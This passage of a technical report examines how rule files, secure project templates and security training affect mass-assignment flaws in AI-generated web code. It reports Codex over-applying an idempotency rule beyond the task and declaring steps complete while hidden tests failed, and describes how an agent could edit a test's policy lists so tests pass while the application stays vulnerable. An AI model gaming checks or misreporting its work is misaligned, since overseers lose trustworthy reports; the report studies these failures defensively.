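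Flood's ranking also shows the risk of scoring code for security without testing whether it works. StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024, came fourth of 27 with 62.8 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 59.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 55.9. Flood attributes differences like these to training data and prompt design, but weaker models may instead write simpler or incomplete code, which gives the detectors less to find. Without functional tests, the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

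The Cisco and Dhuri results are good evidence that concrete rules change how models write code. The improvement appeared in six models, on benchmarks Cisco did not write and in a scanner Dhuri did not design. A rule against binding whole requests would probably also have some effect. But the reductions of 36 and 84 per cent apply to the flaws those tools could detect, and neither figure estimates the reduction in mass assignment.

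## Repository experiments with persistent rule files

More than 60,000 open-source repositories contain a rule file, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Neither the Cisco experiment nor Dhuri's preamble study tested rules stored this way.

Repository experiments show that agents follow concrete instructions in persistent rule files. But the files make each task more expensive, and in one study a loosely worded rule led an agent to write programs that failed their functional tests. None of these experiments measures mass assignment, so they can show whether an agent is likely to follow a rule about request binding, but not how many flaws the rule would prevent.

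### How assistants load rule files

Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic's documentation describes four levels of this file: an organization's managed policy, a user's own file, the project's file, and a private file for one person's work on that project. Claude Code also checks every folder above the one it starts in. It joins all the files it finds, from broadest to most specific, so if a project rule contradicts a company rule, the model receives both.

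Codex uses AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it starts at the project's root folder, walks down to the folder where the developer launched it, and takes at most one file from each folder. Later files take precedence. Codex stops adding files once their total size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Because it adds the root file first, a root file that is too long can prevent Codex from loading a subfolder's rules.

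Cursor, an AI code editor, originally used a single file called .cursorrules. It now also supports AGENTS.md, user rules, team rules, and project rules that apply only to matching file paths, as Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*.

These differences affect whether a rule about user fields is in context when the agent writes a handler. Suppose a team keeps the rule in its `api` folder and a developer launches the agent from the root folder. Claude Code loads `api/CLAUDE.md` when it first reads a file in that folder. Codex does not load `api/AGENTS.md` automatically, because the folder is not on the path from the root to the launch folder. Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imports it.

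Claude Code can also limit a rule to files that match a pattern, such as `src/api/**/*.ts`. It loads the rule when it reads a matching file, so it may write the first handler in an empty folder without the rule. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it reloads the CLAUDE.md file in the root folder but does not automatically reload those in subfolders.

The root file is therefore the safest place for a short statement of who may set which fields. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more context and make the model less likely to follow the instructions.

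### Why a written rule is not a control

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code passes the file's text to the model as a user message, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will comply, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. If two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

Claude Code also has settings, such as a ban on a particular command, that the software enforces regardless of the model's output. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used a language model to identify 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compare them with the settings Anthropic documents. Two security practitioners checked a sample of the language model's results. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules had a matching setting, depending on how close a match was required.

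Permission settings can enforce a ban on running `npm publish`, which releases a software package, because Claude Code can recognize the command. A ban on using `eval()`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code, concerns the content of the code, so enforcing it takes a separate tool such as a scanner. Permission settings also cannot enforce a rule against accepting `role` from ordinary users, because they cannot check which fields a schema declares.

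A developer can add a check with a hook, a shell command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as after every file edit. The hook could run the one-line test that fails if `UserCreate` contains `role` or `balance`. The test would catch the mistake even if the model did not follow the rule file.

### How often rule files mention security

The figures of 14.8 and 4.4 per cent for the security content of rule files come from much smaller samples than the totals often quoted with them.

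The 14.8 per cent figure comes from *Agent READMEs*, for which Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot but labelled the content of only 332 by hand. Security appeared in 14.8 per cent of those 332, or about 49 files, and testing in 75.9 per cent. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about four percentage points either way. Yan nevertheless cites the figure as a share of all 2,303 files.

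The 4.4 per cent figure comes from Sun and colleagues, who collected 12,110 .cursorrules files but analysed the content of only 65 files, including 14 in Cursor's newer format. They caution that this sample is not representative. The figure is the sum of 2.5 per cent for security practices and 1.9 per cent for access control, although a table in the same paper gives 1.0 per cent for access control.

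The two figures also measure different things, since 14.8 per cent is a share of files and 4.4 per cent is a share of labelled passages. If one of a file's 30 passages concerns security, the whole file counts towards the first figure, but only that passage counts towards the second.

The share of files is higher in Yan's data, where the 870 rules came from 201 of the 481 files (42 per cent). But Yan counted any rule whose violation could cause security or privacy harm, including restrictions on the agent's own actions. The language model classified 248 of the 870 as rules about destructive commands. Such rules can protect a project's data without affecting which fields its request handlers accept.

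None of the three studies counts rules about request binding. Sun and colleagues quote mostly general instructions, such as "validate all input data" and "Validate user permissions before any operation".

A rule that names fields also needs updating when the application changes. In Sun and colleagues' collection, which consists mostly of small projects with one maintainer, 67.3 per cent of the files never changed after they were created. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found more activity in repositories with at least five GitHub stars, where developers had modified 59 to 67 per cent of the files in more than one commit, depending on the tool. But these developers mostly added text and seldom removed any, so an outdated rule may remain beside a newer one that contradicts it.

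### Published rules on request binding

OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, offers a long set of sample instructions that developers can copy into a rule file. The sample includes instructions to check the "expected format and length" of user input and to apply role-based access checks "where appropriate". It has no instruction about which fields a client may set. Ana's request would pass the input check, because `admin` is a short, well-formed string. It could also pass the access check, because Ana is allowed to edit that profile. The sample does mention least privilege, and some models might infer the restriction from that.

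OpenSSF advises developers to use only the relevant parts of the sample. It warns that irrelevant instructions can lead a model to write unnecessary or incorrect code to prevent attacks that cannot happen. It also recommends using two follow-up prompts to have the model find problems in its answer and then fix them.

By contrast, Project CodeGuard's framework guide does address request binding, though only for some frameworks.

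The security firm Wiz has released rule files for Flask, Django, React, Node.js, Spring and ASP.NET Core, written with help from Google's Gemini. Its announcement lists five weaknesses that are common in generated code, including code injection and missing authentication, but not mass assignment (CWE-915). Wiz acknowledges that the underlying research is biased, since most studies look only for weaknesses on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous and so can miss other common ones. The announcement doesn't report any tests of the rules.

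According to Wiz, the best rule file is one that an organization writes for itself. Such a file could list the application's privileged fields.

### A vague rule and a precise one

The following rules for the profile handler are illustrations, not examples from a real project. The first is vague:

```markdown
- Validate all user input and follow security best practices.
```

The second names the fields that each kind of client may set:

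```markdown
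## Who may set user fields

- `PATCH /me`: accept only `name`. Drop any other field.
- `PATCH /admin/users/{id}`: administrators may set `name` and `role`.
- Registration: do not accept `role`. Give every new user the role `viewer`.
- New columns: leave them out of input schemas unless the task
  states who may set them.
```

A model could declare `role` as an optional string in the profile schema and arguably still follow the vague rule, because the input would be validated. The precise rule excludes that schema, and a reviewer can check compliance by reading the list of fields. Anthropic similarly recommends instructions that are concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

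The precise rule also applies each restriction only to the requests it concerns, so it avoids blocking administrators or valid requests like the login that failed in Farinha's trial.

The line on new columns covers fields that do not exist yet. If a developer later adds an account balance to the user table, the agent should leave it out of the profile schema. The drawback is that a legitimate new field, such as a nickname, will not be editable until somebody specifies who may change it.

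### Task success and cost

Gloaguen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested whether rule files help agents complete ordinary programming tasks. They used two sets of tasks from Python repositories. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 issues from popular repositories without rule files. CTXBench, which they built for this study, contains 138 tasks from 12 less well-known repositories whose developers had written rule files.

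Each agent attempted every task once with no rule file and once with a file that a coding agent had generated. On CTXBench, it also attempted the task with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the agent's changes passed all the tests. The table shows the average change in success rate across four combinations of agent and model:

| Tasks | File, compared with none | Change in success rate | p-value |
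|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| CTXBench | Generated | −2% | 0.37 |
| CTXBench | Written by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. But the developers' files did significantly better than the automatically generated ones (p = 0.038), which suggests that generated files are a poor substitute for a team's own.

Both kinds of file made the agents' work longer and more expensive. These are the averages per task on CTXBench, where a step is one action such as running a command or editing a file:

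| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 steps, $1.15 | 46.5 steps, $1.33 | 45.3 steps, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 steps, $0.38 | 13.1 steps, $0.57 | 13.6 steps, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 steps, $0.18 | 46.9 steps, $0.20 | 46.6 steps, $0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 31.5 steps, $0.13 | 34.2 steps, $0.15 | 32.8 steps, $0.15 |

On average, the cost rose by 23 per cent with a generated file and by 19 per cent with the developers' file. The agents ran more tests, and they searched and read more of the repository. Many rule files contain an overview of the codebase, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used steps to find and reread the rule file, although the file's text was already in context.

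The agents generally followed concrete instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also used repository-specific tools far more often when the file mentioned them. The lack of improvement in success rates therefore doesn't mean the agents ignored the files.

This is encouraging for a rule about request binding, but using a named tool is easier than leaving a privileged field out of every schema where it does not belong. Gloaguen and colleagues did not measure security, but suggest doing so in future work. They also tested models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

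They recommend limiting rule files to requirements that the repository does not already document. Rules about who may set which fields would usually qualify.

### When two rules conflict

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) adapted the earlier study's preamble into a 278-word rule file and tested it in small Flask repositories. Each repository had a three-step task and 5 to 12 functional tests for the finished program, which the agents could not read. The agents worked with no file, with the rule file, and with a neutral file of about the same length, a control the earlier study lacked.

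Claude Code attempted 20 repositories. Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model attempted 12, although Gemini completed slightly different numbers in each condition. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed. This differs from the functional pass rate, because a program that passes only some of its tests still contributes to the average.

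| Agent | No file | Rule file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex lost almost a third of its score with the rule file, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so the drop was caused by the content of the rules rather than the presence of a file.

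Two of the rules conflicted. One required an idempotency key for any handler that a client might retry, with webhooks and payment calls as examples. The other required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The file also required the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement.

Codex applied the idempotency rule to handlers whose tasks did not mention idempotency keys. In one repository, the task was to build an endpoint that issues API keys, and Codex made it require an `Idempotency-Key` header. The hidden tests followed the task description and never sent that header, so only one of three passed after the first step. The failure persisted because the later steps built on the same code. Applying the rule this way lowered Codex's score in six of its 12 repositories.

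Codex's own tests matched its interpretation and passed. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Dhuri considers this interpretation defensible given the rule's wording, but the other three agents followed the task instead. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the study cannot show how often Codex would make the same choice.

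The study found no security benefit to offset this loss. Dhuri's automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs, but Dhuri then read the code without knowing which condition it came from and found that all 31 were false alarms. No condition produced any real bugs of the kinds checked, so the rule file had none to prevent.

In Dhuri's earlier study, by contrast, almost the same text reduced defects by 84 per cent. One possible reason is that the new task descriptions already specified details such as the time zone for dates and the format for money amounts. The agents could also run tests and revise their code, whereas the models in the earlier study answered a single prompt. The new study does not separate these explanations. None of its checkers tests which fields a client may set, so finding no bugs is not evidence that the programs were free of mass assignment.

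A rule to reject undeclared fields could cause a similar conflict if the task describes a form that sends the whole profile back. An agent that gives the rule priority over the task could write tests that treat the resulting error as correct. The precise rule in the illustration avoids this conflict because it requires the agent to drop extra fields from profile edits.

Dhuri's method could measure mass assignment with two more hidden tests. One would submit `role` in an ordinary profile edit, and the other would check that an administrator can still change `role`. Repeated runs with no rule file, a neutral file, a vague rule and a precise rule that names the fields would show whether naming them helps.

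### Harmful instructions in rule files

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave agents rule files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. Across 36 C and C++ tasks, the share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Each task was run only once per condition, so these differences could be due to chance.

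OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends reviewing changes to rule files as carefully as changes to build and deployment systems.

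## Secure project templates: framework guarantees and case studies

Unlike a rule file, a secure template puts the protection into code that runs with the application. A handler that copies the whole request can then fail or do no harm, even if the AI model generated it without any safeguards.

The case for templates as a defence against mass assignment rests on framework behaviour and case studies, unlike the case for reminders and rule files. Framework documentation establishes what happens to an undeclared field, and real incidents show what happens without that protection. Neither of the two most relevant experiments tested whether templates prevent mass assignment. One counted security violations of every kind in a single project, and the other measured how architectural rules affect working functionality.

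### How Rails came to refuse unlisted fields

Until March 2012, Ruby on Rails let a request update any field of a record unless the developer had restricted it with an allowlist or a denylist. Willis (2012), in *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate*, cites a 2008 article that described four of the five most popular Rails applications as vulnerable.

On 1 March 2012, the developer Egor Homakov asked the Rails maintainers how the framework could force developers to use the allowlist. The maintainers kept the default and replied that developers were responsible for securing their own applications. Three days later, Homakov demonstrated the problem on GitHub, which runs on Rails and hosts the Rails source code. According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*, he attacked through the form for updating public keys, which identify who may push code. He added a key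 to the Rails organization and pushed a file to its repository.

GitHub fixed the form about an hour after the attack and named mass assignment as the root cause. Rails soon changed its default so that developers had to list the permitted fields. GitHub's engineers knew Rails well and already had the allowlist available, yet the form was still vulnerable, which is a strong argument for making protection the default rather than an option.

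Later that month, Rails creator dhh (2012) announced in *Strong parameters* that the list would move from the record's class to the controller, the code that handles requests. Medidata's engineering post *strongly typed parameters* (2014) explains why the location matters. If one handler may set fields A, B and C and another B, C and D, developers often put all four in a single list on the class. If the two handlers serve users with different permissions, each group can then set a field meant only for the other.

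Ruby on Rails' *Action Controller Parameters* documents the current behaviour. For the profile page, it works like this:

```ruby
user.update!(params[:user])                 # raises ForbiddenAttributesError
user.update!(params.expect(user: [:name]))  # changes only the name
```

With the copy-all handler, an ordinary test that edits a name passes in FastAPI but fails in Rails, because Rails raises an error whichever fields the request contains. A coding agent that runs its tests therefore has to list some fields before the handler will work. It can still list the wrong ones, since `params.expect(user: [:name, :role])` also passes the test.

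### Defaults in other frameworks

Laravel also protects records by default. Before a handler can create a record from an array of values, the developer has to define either `$fillable`, an allowlist, or `$guarded`, a denylist. Laravel silently discards any field that is not in `$fillable`.

Both lists belong to the record's class, so Laravel has the problem that Medidata describes. If a developer adds `role` to `$fillable` for an administrators' page, every profile handler that passes on the whole request becomes vulnerable. Project CodeGuard's guide recommends that Laravel developers choose the fields in each handler, which avoids this.

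The table compares the defaults of several frameworks and data-checking libraries. Zod is a TypeScript library that does much the same job as Pydantic.

| Framework or library | Treatment of a field the developer did not list | Change that removes the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Rails | Drops it, and logs it in development and testing | `ActionController::Parameters.permit_all_parameters = true` |
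| Laravel | Drops it | `protected $guarded = [];` |
| Django forms and REST serializers | Ignore it | `fields = "__all__"` |
| Pydantic | Drops it | `extra="allow"` |
| Zod | Drops it | `z.looseObject(...)` in place of `z.object(...)` |
| ASP.NET Core and Spring | Ignore it, unless the handler's input class has a property of that name | Using the record's own class as the input class |

These defaults differ in how much they rely on the model to write safe code. Rails stops a handler that passes on the raw request. Pydantic and Zod act only when a handler uses a schema, so they don't protect a FastAPI handler that accepts a plain `dict`. In ASP.NET Core and Spring, the protection depends on which class the handler accepts. If that class has only `name`, the request's `role` value has no property to set.

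Most of the changes in the last column are easy to search for, so a template can include a check that fails when one of them appears. One less obvious risk is `permit(preferences: {})` in Rails, which accepts a `preferences` object with any contents. This is unsafe if the application keeps a privileged setting inside that object.

### A small FastAPI template

FastAPI doesn't stop a handler from copying a plain `dict` into a record, so a template has to add that protection. The following example adds it for a user record with an ID, a name, a password hash and a role. It omits imports and the login code.

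The first step is to separate what clients send, what the server stores and what the server returns:

```python
class Input(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")

class RegisterInput(Input):
    name: str
    password: str

class ProfileInput(Input):
    name: str

class RoleInput(Input):
    role: Literal["viewer", "editor", "admin"]

class UserRecord(BaseModel):
    id: int
    name: str
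    password_hash: str
    role: str = "viewer"

class UserOutput(BaseModel):
    id: int
    name: str
    role: str
```

The shared class, `Input`, contains a setting but no fields, so a schema that extends it can't inherit a role the way one schema in Khan's thesis did. If the team doesn't control every client, `ignore` avoids failures like the failed login in Farinha's trial.

The second step is to send all updates through one function and give role changes their own handler:

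```python
def save(uid: int, body: Input) -> UserRecord:
    if not isinstance(body, Input):
        raise TypeError("Updates must use an Input schema")
    changes = body.model_dump(exclude_unset=True)
    users[uid] = users[uid].model_copy(update=changes)
    return users[uid]

@app.post("/users", response_model=UserOutput)
def register(body: RegisterInput):
    uid = max(users, default=0) + 1
    users[uid] = UserRecord(id=uid, name=body.name,
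                            password_hash=hash_password(body.password))
    return users[uid]

@app.patch("/me", response_model=UserOutput)
def update_me(body: ProfileInput, uid: int = Depends(current_user_id)):
    return save(uid, body)

@app.patch("/admin/users/{uid}/role", response_model=UserOutput,
           dependencies=[Depends(require_admin)])
def set_role(uid: int, body: RoleInput):
    return save(uid, body)
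```

The type check in `save` is modeled on the Rails error. If a model writes a handler that passes a plain `dict` or a `UserRecord` to `save`, every request to that handler fails, including the ones in ordinary tests.

The third step is a test that submits each privileged field to every route where an ordinary user can write data:

```python
EDITABLE = {"name"}
PRIVILEGED = {"id": 999, "password_hash": "x", "role": "admin"}
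USER_ROUTES = {
    ("POST", "/users"): {"name": "Ben", "password": "a-long-passphrase"},
    ("PATCH", "/me"): {"name": "Ana"},
}
ADMIN_ROUTES = {("PATCH", "/admin/users/{uid}/role")}

def test_every_field_and_route_is_listed():
    assert set(UserRecord.model_fields) == EDITABLE | set(PRIVILEGED)
    writes = {(method, route.path) for route in app.routes
              if isinstance(route, APIRoute)
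              for method in route.methods & {"POST", "PUT", "PATCH"}}
    assert writes == set(USER_ROUTES) | ADMIN_ROUTES

@pytest.mark.parametrize("field", PRIVILEGED)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", USER_ROUTES)
def test_user_cannot_set(route, field, ana):
    body = USER_ROUTES[route]
    attack = body | {field: PRIVILEGED[field]}
    assert ana.request(*route, json=body).is_success
    ana.request(*route, json=attack)
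    assert all(getattr(user, field) != PRIVILEGED[field]
               for user in users.values())

def test_only_admins_change_roles(ana, admin):
    path, body = "/admin/users/1/role", {"role": "editor"}
    assert ana.patch(path, json=body).status_code == 403
    assert admin.patch(path, json=body).is_success
```

Here `ana` and `admin` are test clients logged in as those users. Each test starts with a database that contains only the users named in that test, and Ana has ID 1.

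The second test sends an ordinary request and requires it to succeed, so a server that rejects everything fails. It then adds the privileged field and inspects the stored records. It ignores the response to the attack because dropping the field and rejecting the request are both safe. The last test checks that an administrator can still perform actions that ordinary users cannot.

### How a model can undo the template

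The template guarantees that `save` writes only fields that the handler's schema declares, but it does not determine which fields the schema should declare.

A model could, for example, add `role: str | None = None` to `ProfileInput`. The server would then accept Ana's attack, but the test would fail. An agent that keeps working until its tests pass could respond correctly by removing the field from the schema. It could also move `role` from `PRIVILEGED` to `EDITABLE`, or list `/me` as an administrators' route, which exempts that route from the test's attack. Either of these changes would make the test pass but leave the application vulnerable.

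The lists in the test file are the application's policy in executable form, so the agent should not be free to change them. A team can require a person to approve every change to the file, or run the test from a copy the agent cannot edit. Tests the agent writes itself are a weaker safeguard. In Dhuri's repository study, Codex misread the task, and its own tests passed because they were based on the same misreading.

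A model can also bypass `save` and write to `users` directly. The test still catches this if the handler lets Ana set a privileged field on a listed route. If the agent adds a route or a column in `UserRecord`, the first test fails until somebody lists it. The test covers only user records, so a table of orders or teams needs its own lists. It also checks only one request at a time and doesn't check inside nested objects.

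### When the browser writes straight to the database

Some applications have no request handlers in which to put a schema. Many sites built with Lovable, for example, use Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL databases. Code in the user's browser queries the database through Supabase's interface, so the database itself must control access. It does this with row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may read or change.

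Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes what happened when those rules were missing or wrong. In March 2025, Palmer and a colleague used a script to scan 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase and found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 of them (about 10 per cent). The script only tried to read whole tables, so the figure doesn't show how many projects allowed unauthorised changes to data. It could be too low, since the script visited only home pages and did not log in.

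The evidence on writing data comes from one site, Linkable, which charged a fee to turn a LinkedIn profile into a website. In May 2025, Palmer removed the login header from a request and created a record with `"payment_status": "paid"`, which bypassed the payment. This field is privileged because only the payment system should set it. The attack went beyond mass assignment, since a visitor who had not logged in should not have been able to create the record. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) accordingly classifies the vulnerability as incorrect authorization, CWE-863, rather than CWE-915.

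Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable. Lovable disputes the vulnerability, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The Rails maintainers took much the same position in 2012. That position is harder for Lovable to defend, because its customers may have chosen the product because they don't write code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government-backed database, rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

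Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a row-level policy, not whether the policy was correct.

### Row rules and column permissions

Even a correct row rule doesn't prevent mass assignment. The following policy lets logged-in users update only their own profiles:

```sql
create policy "Users update their own profile" on profiles
  for update to authenticated
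  using ((select auth.uid()) = user_id)
  with check ((select auth.uid()) = user_id);
```

The `using` clause selects the rows a user may update, and the `with check` clause tests the updated row. Ana's attack satisfies both because Ana owns the row before and after the change. Supabase's *Column Level Security* confirms that a policy like this gives the owner access to every column in the row.

To protect `role`, the database also needs a column permission:

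```sql
revoke update on table profiles from authenticated;
grant update (name) on table profiles to authenticated;
```

The first line removes permission to update the table, and the second restores it for `name` alone. PostgreSQL then rejects any update by Ana that includes `role`. The attack on Linkable created a record instead of updating one, so to prevent it a team would have to restrict the `insert` permission in the same way.

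A shorter version, `revoke update (role)`, has no effect while users have permission to update the whole table. Supabase explains this rule, but a later example on the same page creates a table and revokes only the update permission on one column. A model that copies the example would leave that column unprotected on any project where logged-in users have the usual table-wide permission.

A row rule can restrict a column's value to a limited extent. A rule that new records must have the payment status "pending" would have stopped Palmer's request. But `with check` tests the resulting row, not what changed, so a rule that every updated profile must have the role "viewer" would stop Ana and also prevent administrators from editing their own names.

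Supabase advises most users against column permissions and recommends keeping roles in a separate table, which is the database equivalent of separate input schemas. If ordinary users cannot write to that table, row rules on `profiles` are enough, because `profiles` no longer contains a role.

The location of the role also matters because users can edit some of their account's metadata. Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes two sets, `raw_user_meta_data`, which users can edit, and `raw_app_meta_data`, which they can't and which is therefore a safe place for roles. If an application reads roles from `raw_user_meta_data`, users can choose their own role, however good the rules on its tables are.

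The same guide includes example tests for a `profiles` table. They check that owners can edit their own profiles and that strangers cannot, but not whether an owner can change a column that should be off limits. The accompanying SQL lets logged-in users update every column, which is reasonable for the guide's table because it holds only two IDs and an image URL. If an agent adapted the example to a table with a `role` column, every test would pass and Ana's attack would succeed. A template for this kind of application needs one more test, in which the owner tries to change each privileged column.

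### Marri's banking application

*Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (Marri, 2026) combined written security rules with libraries chosen to support them, including FastAPI and Pydantic. The rules formed a "constitution" of 15 principles, each tied to one or more weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. For example, database queries had to use parameters, and every input had to match a strict schema.

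One developer built the same banking application twice with Claude, once with the constitution and once without. Static analysis and manual review found 11 violations in the version without the constitution and three in the version with it, a reduction of 73 per cent. The first secure build took nine days without the constitution and four with it.

This is weak evidence even for security in general. It comes from one project, and a developer who builds an application twice can apply lessons from the first attempt to the second. The developer also had security training. Marri does not report a functional pass rate, so the constitution's effect on working features is unknown. Marri also reports that the application fully implemented all 15 principles but counts three violations, which is hard to reconcile.

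Mass assignment is not among the 15 principles. One of Marri's examples of acceptable code creates a customer record like this:

```python
customer = Customer(**customer_data.dict())
```

This copies every field the input schema declares. The schema printed in the paper has only an email address, a password, a phone number and a date of birth, so customers cannot use this line to set a role or a balance. But if a developer later added `credit_limit` to that schema, new customers could set their own limit, and none of the 15 principles specifically mentions that mistake. Marri acknowledges that constitutional principles do not address flaws in an application's own business logic, which includes who may set which field.

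Marri also found that compliance was 78 per cent when the model had all 15 principles in context and 96 per cent when it had only the three to five relevant to the task. The paper doesn't give the number of requests behind these percentages. If the difference is real, it favours templates, because a rule that the code enforces doesn't need to be in the prompt.

### What the extra structure costs

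The FastAPI template uses five classes and an empty base class for a record with four fields, whereas a careless application might use one class for everything. Before the server will accept a nickname that users can edit, a developer has to change the stored record, the profile schema, the output schema and the list in the test.

Allowlists bring that inconvenience, but Medidata notes that forgetting to list something causes an error, rather than the exploit that the same omission from a denylist would cause. The error is easy to notice when the server reports it. According to Laravel's documentation, silently discarding fields can confuse developers, who see a request succeed but the record stay the same. Laravel therefore has a setting that raises an error instead, which developers can turn on for local work and leave off in production.

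On Adobe's platform, an extension can add a field such as `is_admin` to a class that other code already uses for input. Adobe recommends a separate class for administrators, where extensions can add privileged fields without exposing them to everyone.

A coding agent can write the extra classes quickly, but each one is another place to make a mistake. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how much structural requirements of this sort reduce working functionality, but they did not test security or input schemas.

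Agents had to build the server for a blogging site from scratch, always from the same description of its 19 endpoints. At the lowest level, the prompt specified only the web framework. Higher levels added up to three requirements:

- Clean Architecture, which puts request handlers, business logic, data classes and database access in separate layers.
- A particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
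- A particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that represents database rows as objects.

The tests made 32 requests and checked 291 assertions about the responses. For the eight combinations of agent and model that passed more than half of the assertions at the lowest level, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all the requirements applied. A program that broke a requirement scored zero, but without that penalty the average drop was still 28 points.

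The researchers also created 20 tasks by removing features from repositories that already had this structure and having agents reimplement them. The table covers the seven combinations that attempted both kinds of task. "Fully correct" means a program passed every test and, in the tasks that started from scratch, met every requirement.

| Agent and model | Assertions passed, framework only | Assertions passed, all requirements | Fully correct, framework only | Fully correct, all requirements | Fully correct, existing repository |
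|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 51.7% | 23.7% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 46.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
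| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the share of assertions passed by 19 points, SQLite by 14 and Clean Architecture by 9, while requiring an ORM made almost no difference. Of these requirements, Clean Architecture is the most similar to using separate input, storage and output classes, so its 9-point drop is the closest estimate of how much those classes might lower the share passed. The estimate is rough because dividing a whole program into layers is a bigger demand than writing a few more classes.

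The framework mattered more, with Flask programs passing an average of 49.3 per cent of the assertions across three models and both agents, compared with 25.4 per cent for Django and 24.2 per cent for FastAPI. Dente and colleagues attribute the low scores to behaviour that Django and FastAPI leave implicit, such as FastAPI's automatic validation from type declarations. The FastAPI template relies on this validation to keep `role` out of the profile handler. Stronger models may cope better. In Farinha's trial, nearly all the FastAPI programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a plain prompt passed their functional tests, although those programs were smaller.

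A template also differs from the tasks that caused the steepest drops, because it supplies the structure as working code instead of a description the agent has to implement. The tasks in existing repositories are closer to this, and all seven combinations were fully correct more often on them than when building everything from scratch under the same kinds of requirement. Part of the difference must arise because adding a missing feature takes less code than writing a whole server. GPT-5.2 still completed only about half of the repository tasks, so a good starting structure does not ensure that the agent's additions will work.

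## Training experiments with security-tuned code models

Training changes the code a model tends to write, rather than restricting what that code can do once it runs, as a template does. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, further training made open code models more likely to write programs that both work and resist attack. The gains were often only a few percentage points, and some of the models became less likely to write working code.

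None of the results below measures mass assignment separately. They also may not carry over to it, because the most common kind of security reward cannot distinguish a schema that wrongly declares `role` from a correct one.

### Prefixes, paired code and preferences

The earliest of these methods left the model's weights alone. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, which learns a prefix, a series of numerical vectors that the model processes along with the prompt. It works as follows:

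1. The researchers select examples of vulnerable code and its fixes by hand.
2. They freeze the model and train two prefixes in a single run, one that steers it towards secure code and one towards vulnerable code.
3. A developer attaches the secure prefix whenever the model generates code.

The hand-picked examples gave better security and functionality than a set with about 19 times as many samples of lower quality.

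SafeCoder (2024) changes a model's weights through instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The training makes the model more likely to write the fixed version of a piece of code and less likely to write the vulnerable one. The training set also includes ordinary coding examples, which help the model keep its general ability.

Real-world examples of security fixes are scarce, so *ProSec* (2024) generates its own. It creates coding tasks that are likely to lead a model to write vulnerable code, then collects vulnerable answers and their fixes from the model it will train. The resulting dataset is seven times the size of SafeCoder's. Preference training then makes the fixed answer more likely relative to the vulnerable one.

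### Rewards from scanners and learned judges

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer to copy. The model writes several programs, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, calculate the score, or reward, like this:

r = α · q + (1 − α) · f

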